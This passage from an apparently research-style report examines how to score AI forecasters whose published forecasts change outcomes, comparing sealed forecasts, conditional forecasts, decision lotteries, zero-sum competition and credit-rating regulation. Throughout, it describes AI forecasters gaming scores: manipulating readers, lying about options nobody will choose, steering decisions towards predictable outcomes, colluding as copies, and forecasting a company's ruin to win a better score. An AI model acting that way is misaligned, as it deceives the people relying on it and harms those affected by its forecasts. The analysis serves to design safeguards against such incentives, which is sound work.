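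The remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The estimate implies that a crowd at 40% would move about half a percentage point towards models at 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a move of half a point away from the models to a move of 1.5 points towards them. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

The null result is even weaker evidence about how people behave today. Spiro generated the AI forecasts in 2025, using models that nobody could have consulted in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for only two months. The three models were also much less accurate than the crowd, with Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183 against the crowd's 0.084. Metaculus users had good reason to ignore advice of that quality, but they have less reason now that some AI systems rival the best human forecasters.

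Other experiments show that AI assistance can change people's forecasts. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which access to a language model made human forecasts 23% more accurate. People must have taken some account of the assistant to improve this way, though they may have used its facts and arguments without copying its probabilities.

Evidence on the later steps is thinner. Pérez-Ortiz warns that an AI forecast could make itself come true by swaying decision-makers, markets or public opinion, but presents this as a risk, not an observed effect. Spiro's study ends with the crowd's forecasts and doesn't follow anyone's decisions. The voting game may be the closest evidence on action, since its players responded to a number they thought someone had calculated from a poll. They might have responded similarly if the instructions had credited an AI, but the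 game didn't test this.

### Influence or correct anticipation?

An outcome that matches a famous forecast doesn't show that the forecast caused it. Suppose an AI gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning and she wins. She may have had an 80% chance all along, or she may have had a 60% chance until the forecast discouraged her opponent's supporters and raised it to 80%. A win is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't favor either explanation. The same is true of a hundred such candidates, because about 80 would win either way.

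A track record can reveal influence that makes forecasts inaccurate, but the record may have to be very long. If candidates with a published 80% chance won 85% of the time, a standard test would need about 470 elections to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one American presidential election every four years, that would take nearly 1,900 years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue, in a paper quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), that presidential elections are too rare even to establish how good the forecasters are.

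A resemblance between AI and human forecasts is also weak evidence that the AI influenced people, because both may come from the same source. Spiro compared the topics on which the models and the Metaculus crowd tended to overestimate probabilities. On questions settled before ChatGPT existed, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. The crowd can't have learned this pattern from chatbots, but the models may have learned it from human writing, or both may have drawn on the same news. With only five topics, the similarity could also be partly luck.

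Researchers can identify a forecast's influence on an event only if the forecast changes for reasons unrelated to the event's own causes. The random win probabilities in the voting game met this condition, as did the random bets on Manifold. Someone could extend the Manifold experiment by placing many more random bets and checking which events happened.

That would require a large experiment. Suppose all the markets start at 50%, researchers push half of them up five points and the other half down five points, and the prices never recover. If the true probability of each event moved as much as the price (L = 1), researchers would need about 800 settled markets for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If L were 0.1, they would need about 78,000. An influence that weak would be nearly impossible to find in an ordinary track record, but a forecaster seeking the best Brier score would also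 misreport by at most five percentage points.

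## Sealed, conditional and competing forecasts: proposals for scoring an influential forecaster

The organisers of a forecasting test can create the random variation that ordinary track records lack by collecting a forecast on every question and drawing lots to decide which forecasts to publish. The rest are sealed forecasts, which the organisers withhold from everyone who could act on them until the outcome is known. If only sealed forecasts count towards the score, the forecaster can't improve its score by influencing events.

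### Scoring only what nobody reads

The idea comes from research on the safety of very capable AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions, which is what "oracle" means in their title. They worried that it might choose answers that manipulate its users. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and gives the AI a reward of

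I × S,

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if it wasn't. When people do get to read the answer, the AI earns nothing.

The newspaper's AI could cause a bank run by forecasting one, but it would gain nothing by frightening depositors, because published forecasts aren't scored. If the chance of a run is 10% when depositors see no forecast, its best forecast is 10%.

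The AI has to submit its forecast before the draw that decides which forecasts are sealed, because if it knew which would be public, it could be honest only in the sealed ones. The size of the sealed share doesn't change the best forecast, but with a smaller share the record takes longer to become informative. With a tenth of the questions sealed, the margin of error on the average score is about three times as wide as if every question counted.

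A sealed score rewards the AI for forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When it was public, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

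Which number is more useful depends on who will use it. The dam's managers at Aldbridge need to know the chance of a flood if they do nothing, and a sealed score encourages the AI to estimate that chance. An ambulance service deciding how much fuel to store needs a forecast that accounts for how drivers will react to the forecast itself.

Sealing one AI's forecast achieves little if another AI publishes the same number. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against putting a hidden question to a second AI, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise notes that the safety of such designs depends on how several AIs interact. A tournament with more than a hundred bots should therefore choose questions at random and seal every bot's forecast on them, although it can't seal the price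 on a prediction market.

Readers also need proof that nobody rewrote a sealed forecast after the event. Financial researchers have already solved most of this problem. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) kept its forecasts of when market bubbles would end secret until 1 May 2010, but immediately published a digital fingerprint of each document, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character does. A later round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), promised to reveal every forecast, successful or not, so that the researchers couldn't quietly drop their failures. An AI's forecast would need some random text added before its fingerprint was calculated, because an outsider could otherwise try every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

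Some variants let people read every forecast. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the AI plans in an imaginary world where no one reads its answer, but people can read it in the real world. An outside scorer then has no unread forecasts to check and must trust the AI's design.

### Measuring the influence

Because the draw is random, the published and sealed questions should be alike apart from publication. A difference in how often the events happen is therefore evidence of influence. Suppose events happen 50% of the time when the forecast is sealed and 60% when it is public. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

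(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 questions.

Detecting a shift of five points would take about 1,560 questions per group. Detecting a ten-point shift would take about 770 questions in total if the organisers seal half of them, but about 2,170 if they seal only one in ten.

A comparison of overall frequencies can miss influence that works in both directions. Suppose publishing the forecasts raises the frequency of events given an 80% chance from 80% to 90%, and lowers the frequency of events given a 20% chance from 20% to 10%. With equal numbers of each, half the events happen whether or not the forecasts are published. The organisers should therefore compare published 80% forecasts with sealed 80% forecasts, and do the same at other levels. In this example, the comparison at 80% takes about 200 questions per group.

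The sealed questions would also help with Chan's audits, which require an estimate of how likely the event was before the forecast influenced it. The share of sealed 80% forecasts whose events occurred provides an average estimate, but not one for any single event.

### Withholding a useful warning

Sealing a forecast harms people when the forecast is a warning they could have used. At Aldbridge, where a timely release of water cuts the chance of a flood from 70% to 10%, sealing a warning that the managers would have acted on causes 0.6 extra floods on average. Sealing 385 such warnings would cause about 231 extra floods.

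A large effect can be detected with fewer warnings. About a dozen sealed and a dozen published would usually be enough to detect a drop in the flood rate from 70% to 10%. But withholding the sealed warnings would still lead to about seven extra floods, and the people living beside the river haven't consented to the experiment.

Doctors face a similar problem when they give some patients in a trial no treatment. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works, and the same could be said of a new forecaster's warnings. This defence weakens as evidence of the forecaster's skill accumulates. But a new forecaster also has few readers, so an early experiment will probably find little influence. Once the forecaster has a credential and people follow its advice, the early estimate of its influence is out of date and a new experiment is harder to justify.

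The organisers could exempt dangerous events from sealing, but they should choose the exempt questions before seeing any forecasts. If they instead published every disaster forecast above 50%, an AI unsure of its judgment on a question could announce 51% to avoid being scored on it. Exempting whole topics is safer, but the record then contains no evidence of the AI's skill on those topics. A high score on sealed questions about film awards and product launches wouldn't show that the AI can forecast floods.

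### One forecast for each policy

A conditional forecast lets people act on all the information. The forecaster publishes a probability for each possible response, and the organisers score the one for the response people choose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes conditional forecasts when it projects global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues show how conditional forecasts help in their epidemic example. No single forecast of the wave can be right, because an alarming one leads officials to prevent it by social distancing and a reassuring one lets it happen. But two conditional forecasts can both be right, one giving a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and the other a 0% chance with it. Officials who choose the policy with the lower chance of a wave will impose distancing, and no wave will follow. That outcome tests only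 the second forecast.

Making a forecast conditional on a particular response removes the forecast's own influence if it affects the event only through that response. If a frightening forecast of an epidemic wave makes people stay at home whatever officials decide, the chance of a wave without official distancing rules still depends on the forecast.

Hidden information can cause a subtler failure. Suppose officials also receive confidential hospital reports. They impose distancing after any alarming forecast, but after a reassuring one they impose it only if the reports are alarming. If distancing doesn't always prevent a wave, waves will be more common when distancing follows a reassuring forecast, because those are the cases with bad hospital reports. The chance of a wave with distancing then depends on the forecast again.

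Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can affect which, we can't be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists unless both problems are absent. They concede that assuming both are absent may be hard to justify in practice.

The list of responses must also be detailed enough. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a professor who asks how much he will enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying the dish. An AI could predict that he won't enjoy his meal at one of them, and he might then order something cheap there, making the prediction come true. Naming every dish at every restaurant would prevent this but make the list very long. Hudson shows that, with suitable scoring, the professor could search the list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 possible meals would take about ten comparisons.

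### Lying about the option nobody will choose

Even when conditioning removes the forecast's direct influence, the forecaster can still influence which option people choose. Suppose a manager asks an AI how likely each of two programmers, Ana and Ben, is to finish a project on time, and hires the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% for Ana and 25% for Ben, the same as in an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from earlier work on decision-making.

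If the AI is honest, the manager hires Ana and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely gives Ana 20%, the manager hires Ben, the worse programmer. Only the AI's honest 25% forecast for Ben is then scored, and its expected score improves to 0.19 because his failure is easier to predict. Ana never does the project, so nobody discovers the lie.

The forecasts that do get scored can also be false. Boeken and colleagues prove that under the Brier, logarithmic and similar rules, there is always some way of choosing between options that makes a false forecast for the chosen option score best. This can happen if an honest forecast leads people to choose an option whose results are hard to predict, while a slightly false one leads them to choose a more predictable option.

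They propose two repairs. One is to reward the AI mainly for the quality of the decision. Let U be 1 if the project finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. The manager could give the AI

U + 0.2 × (1 − Brier score),

where higher totals are better. An honest AI expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If it gets Ben hired, it expects only 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. The accuracy part prevents it from giving Ana 90%, which would lead to the same hire but a worse Brier score. The multiplier has to be smaller than the difference in expected U between the two programmers, here 0.25, or accuracy could become more valuable than a good decision.

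This suits a manager with a clear goal, but it makes a poor basis for a leaderboard, because an AI that advised on easy projects would get higher totals than an equally accurate one that advised on hard ones. Hudson also objects that people often can't specify what they value well enough to reward it.

The other repair extends the method, described earlier, of estimating the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, which gives the AI no reward for steering people towards a predictable policy. If n comparable cases follow the same forecast f and the same policy, and the event happens in a share s of them, the estimate is

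(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term removes the part of the gap that chance would produce even if the forecast were perfect. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance of a wave if a town imposes distancing, 20 similar towns impose it, and eight have a wave. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/19, or about −0.003, so the results are compatible with a perfect forecast. If 14 of the towns had a wave, the estimate would be about 0.15.

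Boeken and colleagues prove that the method works even when the forecast affects the event by other routes, provided a correct forecast exists. But each policy needs at least two comparable outcomes, and usually far more for a precise estimate. Infections spread between neighbouring towns, so the towns may not count as separate cases. The method also can't measure the accuracy of forecasts for policies that nobody tries.

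### Choosing by lottery

A forecast for an untried policy cannot be scored, because it has no outcome. If the manager hires Ana, nobody will know whether Ben would have finished on time. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues solve this by having the decision-maker leave part of the choice to chance. The manager might hire the programmer with the higher forecast with 90% probability and the other with 10% probability. She then divides the AI's score for the programmer hired by the probability that person had of being hired, so the score for the less likely hire is multiplied by ten.

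These weights cancel the hiring probabilities, because each programmer's chance of being hired times one over that chance is 1. The expected total is therefore the sum of the ordinary scores for both forecasts. An honest AI expects 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whichever programmer is more likely to be hired. If it instead forecasts 20% for Ana, her part rises to 0.34 and the total to 0.53. Lower scores are better, so the AI can no longer improve its expected score by steering the manager towards Ben.

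Chen and colleagues designed the method for decision markets, in which traders earn money by improving the current forecast for each option. A trader who knows something new only about the weaker candidate cannot profit unless the manager hires that candidate, so she has a reason to disparage the other one. The lottery removes this reason too.

They also prove that the strict guarantee requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. If the manager will never choose an option, an AI gets the same score whether its forecast for that option is right or wrong. The chance can be small, but the score for an option with a 0.1% chance is multiplied by 1,000, which makes the record very noisy and could make the payment enormous. If the largest unweighted payment for an option is $50 and the manager has a budget of $5,000, the option needs at least a 1% chance.

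It is also hard to believe that the manager would hire Ben when the lottery picked him. Chen and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible behavior". In an epidemic, officials would have to be willing to let a wave spread because of a random number. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option could be chosen. This makes the lottery simpler to run, but decision-makers would still find it just as hard to accept.

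*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) avoids the lottery by collecting all the reports at the same time. Under certain technical conditions, a forecaster who can't see the others' reports will think every option has some chance of winning. AI forecasters built on similar models might be able to guess one another's reports, which would weaken this protection.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

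Hudson shows that competition can replace the lottery. At least two AIs give conditional forecasts, and each one's result is its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, so the results add up to zero. Steering the manager towards an option whose outcome is easy to predict improves every AI's score by the same amount, so no AI gains on its rivals.

In Hudson's main version, the manager must also believe the most favourable forecast for each programmer and hire whoever then looks best. Suppose one AI gives Ana 20% while its rival gives her the correct 50%. The manager believes the rival and hires Ana, and the first AI's expected Brier score is worse by 0.3², or 0.09. If both AIs give her 20%, the manager hires Ben and they tie, but either could have gained 0.09 on the other by giving the correct forecast. Exaggeration also fails, because an AI that gives Ben 60% gets him hired but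 then has an expected score 0.12 worse than its honest rival's.

Hudson proves that when no AI can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts, the manager chooses the best option and every AI forecasts that option's outcome honestly. Among scoring methods that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The AIs may still give somewhat inaccurate forecasts for options that the manager rejects. A partial lottery would also discourage these inaccuracies, and unlike Chen and colleagues' lottery, it can exclude disastrous options.

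The proof assumes that every AI's estimates match the true probabilities, and it can fail if one AI is better informed than another. Suppose Ana's chance is 50% and Ben's is 40%. Both AIs estimate Ana's chance correctly, but one puts Ben's at 40% and the other at 10%. If both report their estimates, the manager hires Ana and the AIs tie. But the better-informed AI can give Ben 51% and get him hired. Its forecast is then 11 points too high while its rival's is 30 points too low, so it wins by 0.3² − 0.11², or about 0.08. The manager again ends up with the worse programmer, this time because one AI scores better by exposing the other's error.

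Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, whose true probabilities came from a randomly generated neural network. An AI trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the simulated decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Its forecasts for the chosen actions improved, but its average accuracy across all actions fell, and the quality of the decisions stopped improving. Competing AIs kept improving in both average accuracy and decision quality. Competition also stopped the steering in AIs that had already learned it, and the version in which one model made two different forecasts did so faster than training on questions that the AI couldn't influence. Hudson left tests with real-world data to future work.

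Competition can also help with ordinary forecasts, although Hudson's theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose two AIs forecast the petrol shortage, and drivers respond to the average of their forecasts. An AI scored alone does best by publishing 0%. If it is instead scored on the difference between its Brier score and its rival's, its best forecast is the honest 33%, whatever the rival publishes. An AI that published 0% against an honest rival would lose by 0.067.

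That protection disappears if the AIs act together. If both publish 0%, they tie, just as they would if both published 33%. A company that entered both could have them publish whatever it liked without lowering either result. Ana's manager has the same problem if both AIs give her 20% and stick to it. In theory, one of them would gain by telling the truth, but two copies of one model may both do so or both stay silent.

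Copies do have the advantage of knowing the same things, as the proof requires. Rivals from different companies are less likely to collude but more likely to have unequal knowledge, and they may still share mistakes, as Kota's three models did. An organiser could pair each AI with rivals of similar skill from other companies and change the pairings often. This would make collusion harder but wouldn't ensure that the AIs knew the same things.

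Relative scores also aren't enough to show skill. Two forecasters who agree both score zero whether they are excellent or terrible, so the organisers would need to publish ordinary scores as well.

### Questions that settle quickly

An easier precaution is to ask about events so soon that people have little time to change them. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that chose short horizons because unforeseen changes in public health policy would hardly affect the numbers. Someone who falls ill today may not appear in the statistics for days, so a new policy has little effect on next week's total.

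This works only when the forecast's readers react slowly. Depositors can empty a bank in a day, and traders react to a forecast in seconds. Short-term questions can also be easier for a bettor to manipulate, as Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts were. And they test a different skill, since an AI that is good at forecasting next week's infections may be bad at forecasting next winter's.

For some questions, publishing the forecast doesn't matter much at any horizon. If an AI's answers will be public, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it only questions whose outcomes don't depend on its answer, or whose best answer would stay the same after publication. For example, it could forecast which of ten companies will grow fastest if publicity from the forecast can't change which company wins, even if it raises the winner's sales.

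### What an evaluator has to control

The proposals make very different demands on whoever runs the test.

| Proposal | What the evaluator must control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecasts | Who sees the forecasts, including those of similar AIs | Withholds useful warnings |
| Reward for good decisions | The definition of a good outcome, and a decision-maker who follows the forecasts | Doesn't measure accuracy alone |
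| Estimated squared gap | Several comparable cases for each forecast and policy | Can't score one-off events |
| Lottery over policies | The decision itself | Sometimes imposes a bad policy |
| Zero-sum competition | The choice of rivals and how the decision-maker uses their forecasts | Collusion and unequal knowledge |
| Short horizons | The deadlines of the questions | Fast reactions, and no test of long-range skill |

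A leaderboard's organisers control the deadlines, the scoring formula and the publication of submitted forecasts, but not governments, dam managers or employers. Sealing is therefore the most practical way for them to measure influence, while lotteries and Hudson's full procedure suit an organisation that asks for forecasts about its own decisions better.

No AI leaderboard appears to have sealed a random share of its forecasts, or used any of the other methods to limit influence. Some existing tests are partly protected by accident. Alur and colleagues' main test used markets that had already settled, so its forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes, but it also couldn't show what would happen once people acted on the AI's advice. Metaculus's comparison of bots and professionals used a zero-sum score, though its purpose was to see which team was better.

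Metaculus could begin with low-stakes questions and hide all the bots' posts on a random half of them until each outcome is known. With 100 such questions a season, it would need nearly eight seasons to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point shift.

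## Credit ratings: an existing credential for forecasters who affect outcomes

Credit rating agencies faced the problem of influential forecasts long before AI forecasters existed. Companies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) forecast whether borrowers will repay their debts and give each forecast as a grade. Moody's scale runs from Aaa, the safest, down to C. American law gives the agencies official status and requires them to publish their track records, even though a low grade can itself push a borrower towards default.

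### How a downgrade weakens a borrower

When an agency lowers a company's grade, lenders may take this as bad news and demand more interest. Some investors may be unable to lend at all, because regulations restrict their holdings of low-rated bonds. A 1936 rule already tied American banks' bond holdings to ratings, according to Carrier Management (2013). The company's contracts may also contain rating triggers, clauses that impose harsher terms, such as a higher interest rate or early repayment, if its grade falls too far. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported such triggers. Higher payments leave the company with less cash for a bad year, which makes default more likely and gives the agency grounds to lower the grade again.

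The energy company Enron had several rating triggers when it collapsed in December 2001. A few days later, S&P explained in a report that it usually ignored triggers when setting a grade: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But a company with triggers may default sooner than an otherwise identical company without them, so giving both the same grade can't be right. In 2004 S&P republished the report with a correction, in which it acknowledged that triggers could affect a grade.

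### Several accurate grades for one company

A hypothetical retailer shows how the loop can make more than one grade accurate. The retailer owes $100 million and defaults if its annual profit before interest is less than its interest bill. This profit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $3.5 million. An agency gives the retailer one of three grades, and lenders set the interest based on the grade. The last two columns show the actual chance of default at two levels of average profit.

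| Grade | Chance of default it stands for | Interest bill | Average profit $12 million | Average profit $11 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 5% | $6 million | 4% | 8% |
| B | 5% to 25% | $9 million | 20% | 28% |
| C | above 25% | $11 million | 39% | 50% |

If average profit is $12 million, any of the three grades would be accurate once issued, like the three self-consistent forecasts of a bank run. Each grade leads to a level of interest that justifies it, low for an A and high for a C.

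If the average profit falls to $11 million, only a C rating is accurate. A drop of about 8% in average profit therefore lowers the retailer's rating by two grades and raises its chance of default from 4% to 50%. The agencies call this kind of collapse a credit cliff.

Manso's model (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2013) has the same loop but treats default as the shareholders' decision. The company's cash flow varies at random, and shareholders stop paying the debt once cash flow is so low that keeping the company alive is no longer worth it to them. Higher interest makes them default sooner. The agency wants each grade to match the probability of default within a fixed period, so it has to give a lower grade if shareholders will default sooner.

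Manso finds the most lenient accurate policy by starting from the most lenient grades possible, working out when the shareholders would default, adjusting the grades to match, and repeating this until nothing changes. Starting from the harshest grades gives the harshest accurate policy. If the two results are the same, there is only one accurate policy. This is always the case when the interest doesn't depend on the grade, so that the agency merely observes the company.

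In Manso's main numerical example, expected bankruptcy costs are about 10% of the value of the company's assets under the harsh policy and close to zero under the lenient one. Both policies are accurate, so accuracy can't be the reason for choosing between them. The harsh policy may even get a better score if it makes default nearly certain, just as the newspaper's AI scored best by causing a bank run.

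Manso concludes that an agency should also care about the borrower's survival, and suggests that borrowers pay it a small fee while they stay solvent. The agency would then choose the most lenient of the accurate policies. This arrangement resembles the industry's existing practice of charging the borrowers it rates, which critics attack most. The fee must be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation. Thomas McGuire, a former vice president of Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency's main concern was "preserving our track record", but Manso also cites evidence that agencies gave large issuers of mortgage-backed securities unduly favourable ratings.

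The case for leniency depends on the assumption that money is lost only through bankruptcy, but a real company can also waste its lenders' money by staying open too long. The stronger result is that someone has to choose between accurate forecasts using a criterion other than accuracy.

### Separating the grade from the bad news

Bond prices usually fall after a downgrade, but the bad news that prompted it could have lowered them anyway. Researchers therefore again need a change in ratings that is unrelated to the borrowers.

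In April 1982 Moody's divided its grades more finely, so that a company with an A now had an A1, A2 or A3, although nothing had happened to the companies themselves. Kliger and Sarig (2000), whose study Manso summarises, found that the interest rate on a company's bonds fell if it received an A1 and rose if it received an A3. Investors could still learn something about the agency's opinion from the finer grades, so the study doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of automatic reactions.

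Kisgen and Strahan (2010) came closer to doing that. In 2003 American regulators recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, so its existing ratings began to count under investment rules. Investors could already read those ratings, and only their official status changed. Afterwards, borrowing costs fell for companies that Dominion had rated more highly than the other recognised agencies had. The fall was about 0.39 percentage points for each extra grade step.

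For the retailer with an A and an average profit of $12 million, 0.39 points would add $390,000 to its interest bill and raise its chance of default from 4.3% to 5.4%. The usual effect of one step is therefore probably modest for a sound company, but it could be much larger for one near a trigger or already short of cash. Neither study tracked whether more of the companies defaulted, so they provide evidence for only the first part of the loop.

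Investors may also follow a rating because they expect others to. In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu compared experimental markets with and without a rating agency. Ratings strongly affected where participants put their money, mainly by changing their beliefs about what other investors would do. Inflated ratings tended to improve results by helping investors coordinate on funding a company. This supports Manso's view that leniency can help, at least in a laboratory where the experimenters decide how much a funded company earns.

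### What American registration certifies

An agency that wants official status in the United States registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, as a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The U.S. Code's *§ 78o–7* requires the application to describe the agency's methods and conflicts of interest and include performance statistics for short, medium and long periods. New applicants generally also need statements from at least ten large institutional investors who have used the ratings for three years.

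The SEC may not regulate the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. It examines every agency at least once a year, but mainly to check whether the agency follows its own procedures and manages its conflicts of interest. According to Carrier Management, the examinations reported in 2013 found that one large agency and five smaller ones had departed from their own methods. Under one provision that concerns accuracy, the SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. In deciding this, the SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings have been inaccurate over a sustained period.

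Registration is therefore a narrower credential than its name suggests. The law forbids agencies to imply that the government has approved their abilities. This ban may have had little practical effect, because the Dominion case suggests that regulations can give a registered agency's ratings extra weight whatever the agency says about itself.

Anyone can use the published record to judge the forecasts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g–8* (2021) requires an agency to assess the probability of default and define each grade clearly. A neighbouring rule requires it to publish its rating history free of charge in a machine-readable format and update it at least monthly. The history must include withdrawn ratings and the reason for each withdrawal. Otherwise an agency could drop a rating just before a default and keep the failure out of its statistics.

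The agency can wait up to 12 months to add a rating to this history if the borrower or another party to the bond issue paid for the rating, and up to 24 months otherwise. These delays hardly matter to a researcher comparing ten years of ratings, but they make it harder to notice that an agency has recently become worse. The rules improve the evidence about a forecaster but don't reduce its influence, so even a perfectly kept record would contain the defaults that the ratings had caused.

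### Money and independence

Conflict-of-interest rules protect the forecasts themselves. Agencies must keep sales staff from influencing ratings, and a compliance officer's pay can't depend on the agency's financial results. If a rating analyst leaves to work for a company she recently rated, the agency must check whether a conflict influenced her work. If it finds that a conflict did, it must revise or confirm the rating within 15 days or, failing that, announce that the rating is under review.

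Disclosure is not enough for some conflicts of interest. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. In March, the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, from this rule. An insurance company had requested so many ratings that Egan-Jones expected to exceed the limit for 2025. The SEC was concerned that the client could influence the agency, and noted that Egan-Jones usually gives private ratings only to the client who orders them, so outsiders have little chance to notice a problem.

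On the same day, the SEC (2026) began proceedings on Egan-Jones's application to register for two more classes, asset-backed and government securities. It had revoked the company's registration for both in 2013. The doubts the SEC published were about the investors' statements and whether the company had adequate resources, not about how often its grades had proved right. The SEC turned the application down on 12 August 2026, but Egan-Jones says its existing registrations continue.

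The regime also still applies to the other agencies. The SEC registered another applicant in January 2026 (SEC, *NRSRO Orders and Notices*), and one of its record-keeping rules affects 11 agencies, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026).

### Reducing automatic reliance

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to reduce the influence of credit ratings directly. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to search its regulations, "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" (quoted in Mollengarden, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*), and choose another standard of creditworthiness.

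The SEC was still replacing references to ratings in June 2023, when it changed part of a regulation on trading during securities offerings to use credit risk models instead (Lizarraga, 2023). The international Basel standards use outside ratings to decide how much capital banks need, but Section 939A rules this out in the United States, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

In Manso's model, a company whose interest doesn't depend on its grade has only one accurate rating policy. Removing ratings from regulations brings real companies closer to this case, but private contracts can still contain rating triggers, and investors can still choose to follow a famous agency. The 0.39 points that Kisgen and Strahan measured roughly indicate how much official status mattered before the change, but not how much influence the reform removed, because it was gradual and left these other sources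 of influence in place.

The European Union's Regulation 462/2013 requires financial institutions to make their own credit assessments and not to rely solely or mechanically on ratings. It also requires rating agencies to publish a calendar of their government ratings in advance, with no more than three dates a year for ratings that a government didn't request. Agencies must publish the ratings on Fridays, outside trading hours, so that investors have a weekend to read the reasons before they can sell.

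The calendar makes a sudden panic less likely, but a bad grade can still raise a government's borrowing costs on Monday. Traders also know when to expect the news and may sell beforehand. An agency can depart from the calendar if its legal duties require it and it explains why. Otherwise, it may have to wait weeks to change a grade it no longer believes. The wait keeps markets calmer but makes the agency's record less accurate.

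### What carries over to AI forecasters

The history rules would suit AI forecasters well. A developer could publish every forecast, including withdrawn ones, with its date and the version of the system that made it. This would stop a company from running several bots and showing customers only the best.

Disclosure of financial interests is just as relevant, because a developer that trades on prediction markets could gain by publishing a forecast that moves a price. FutureSearch, for example, has traded on Kalshi while its AI competed in forecasting tournaments. The limit on large clients could also be adapted to AI developers, since a developer that gets a third of its revenue from an insurer has a reason to avoid forecasts that would hurt the insurer's business. Rating agencies are banned from rating a client that supplies so much of their revenue, whereas UMA's voters can settle contracts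 on which they have bet.

The most useful lesson is that relying on a forecast automatically can reward the forecaster for causing harm. Suppose a bank's loan contract demands immediate repayment if a certain AI puts a company's chance of default above 20%. The company has a 19% chance of default if it keeps the loan and a 90% chance if it must repay at once. Either forecast would be accurate once made, but the expected Brier score is 0.15 for 19% and 0.09 for 90%, and lower is better. An AI seeking the best score would therefore forecast 90%, which would probably ruin the company. Deleting the clause removes this particular incentive without changing the AI or the scoring rule. The bank could still read the forecast, along with the company's accounts, before deciding what to do.

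That separation could fail if every bank used the same AI for its "own" assessment. Lenders might then act together whenever the AI's forecast changed, even if no regulation mentioned the AI. Supervisors would have to check which systems banks use as well as what the rules require.

Other parts of the credit-rating regime apply less well to AI forecasters. Borrowers commonly pay for their own ratings, but most buyers of AI forecasts will probably want information about someone or something else, such as a river or an election. Manso's fee, which gives the agency an interest in the borrower's survival, therefore has no obvious counterpart. However, a company that commissioned a forecast about itself would create the same conflict of interest.

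Rating agencies are also slow, and critics have long complained that they downgrade too late. An AI can revise its forecast every few minutes. Limiting it to three publication dates a year would make it useless for flood warnings, and publishing its forecast history monthly could still leave thousands of revisions to score. The organisers would have to decide in advance which forecasts count, such as the one in force at noon each day, so that a developer couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards.

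Credit rating and AI forecasting also differ in their number of forecasters. S&P and Moody's issued about 82% of the 2.11 million ratings in an SEC count cited by Egan-Jones, a competitor with an interest in showing that the two firms dominate. Metaculus's spring tournament had 173 bots, although bots built on the same models may make the same mistakes.

More competition wouldn't necessarily make influence safer. Manso extended the model to two agencies that each try to be more accurate than the other. If interest depends on the lower of the two grades, only the harshest accurate policy survives. When both agencies are lenient, either can switch to harsh grades, which raises the company's interest and makes default more likely, so the harsh grades become accurate and the rival's become wrong. If interest depends on the higher grade, the most lenient accurate policy survives instead. Both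 kinds of contract are common. Manso cites a random sample of 50 loan contracts with rating triggers, of which 22 used the highest grade, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

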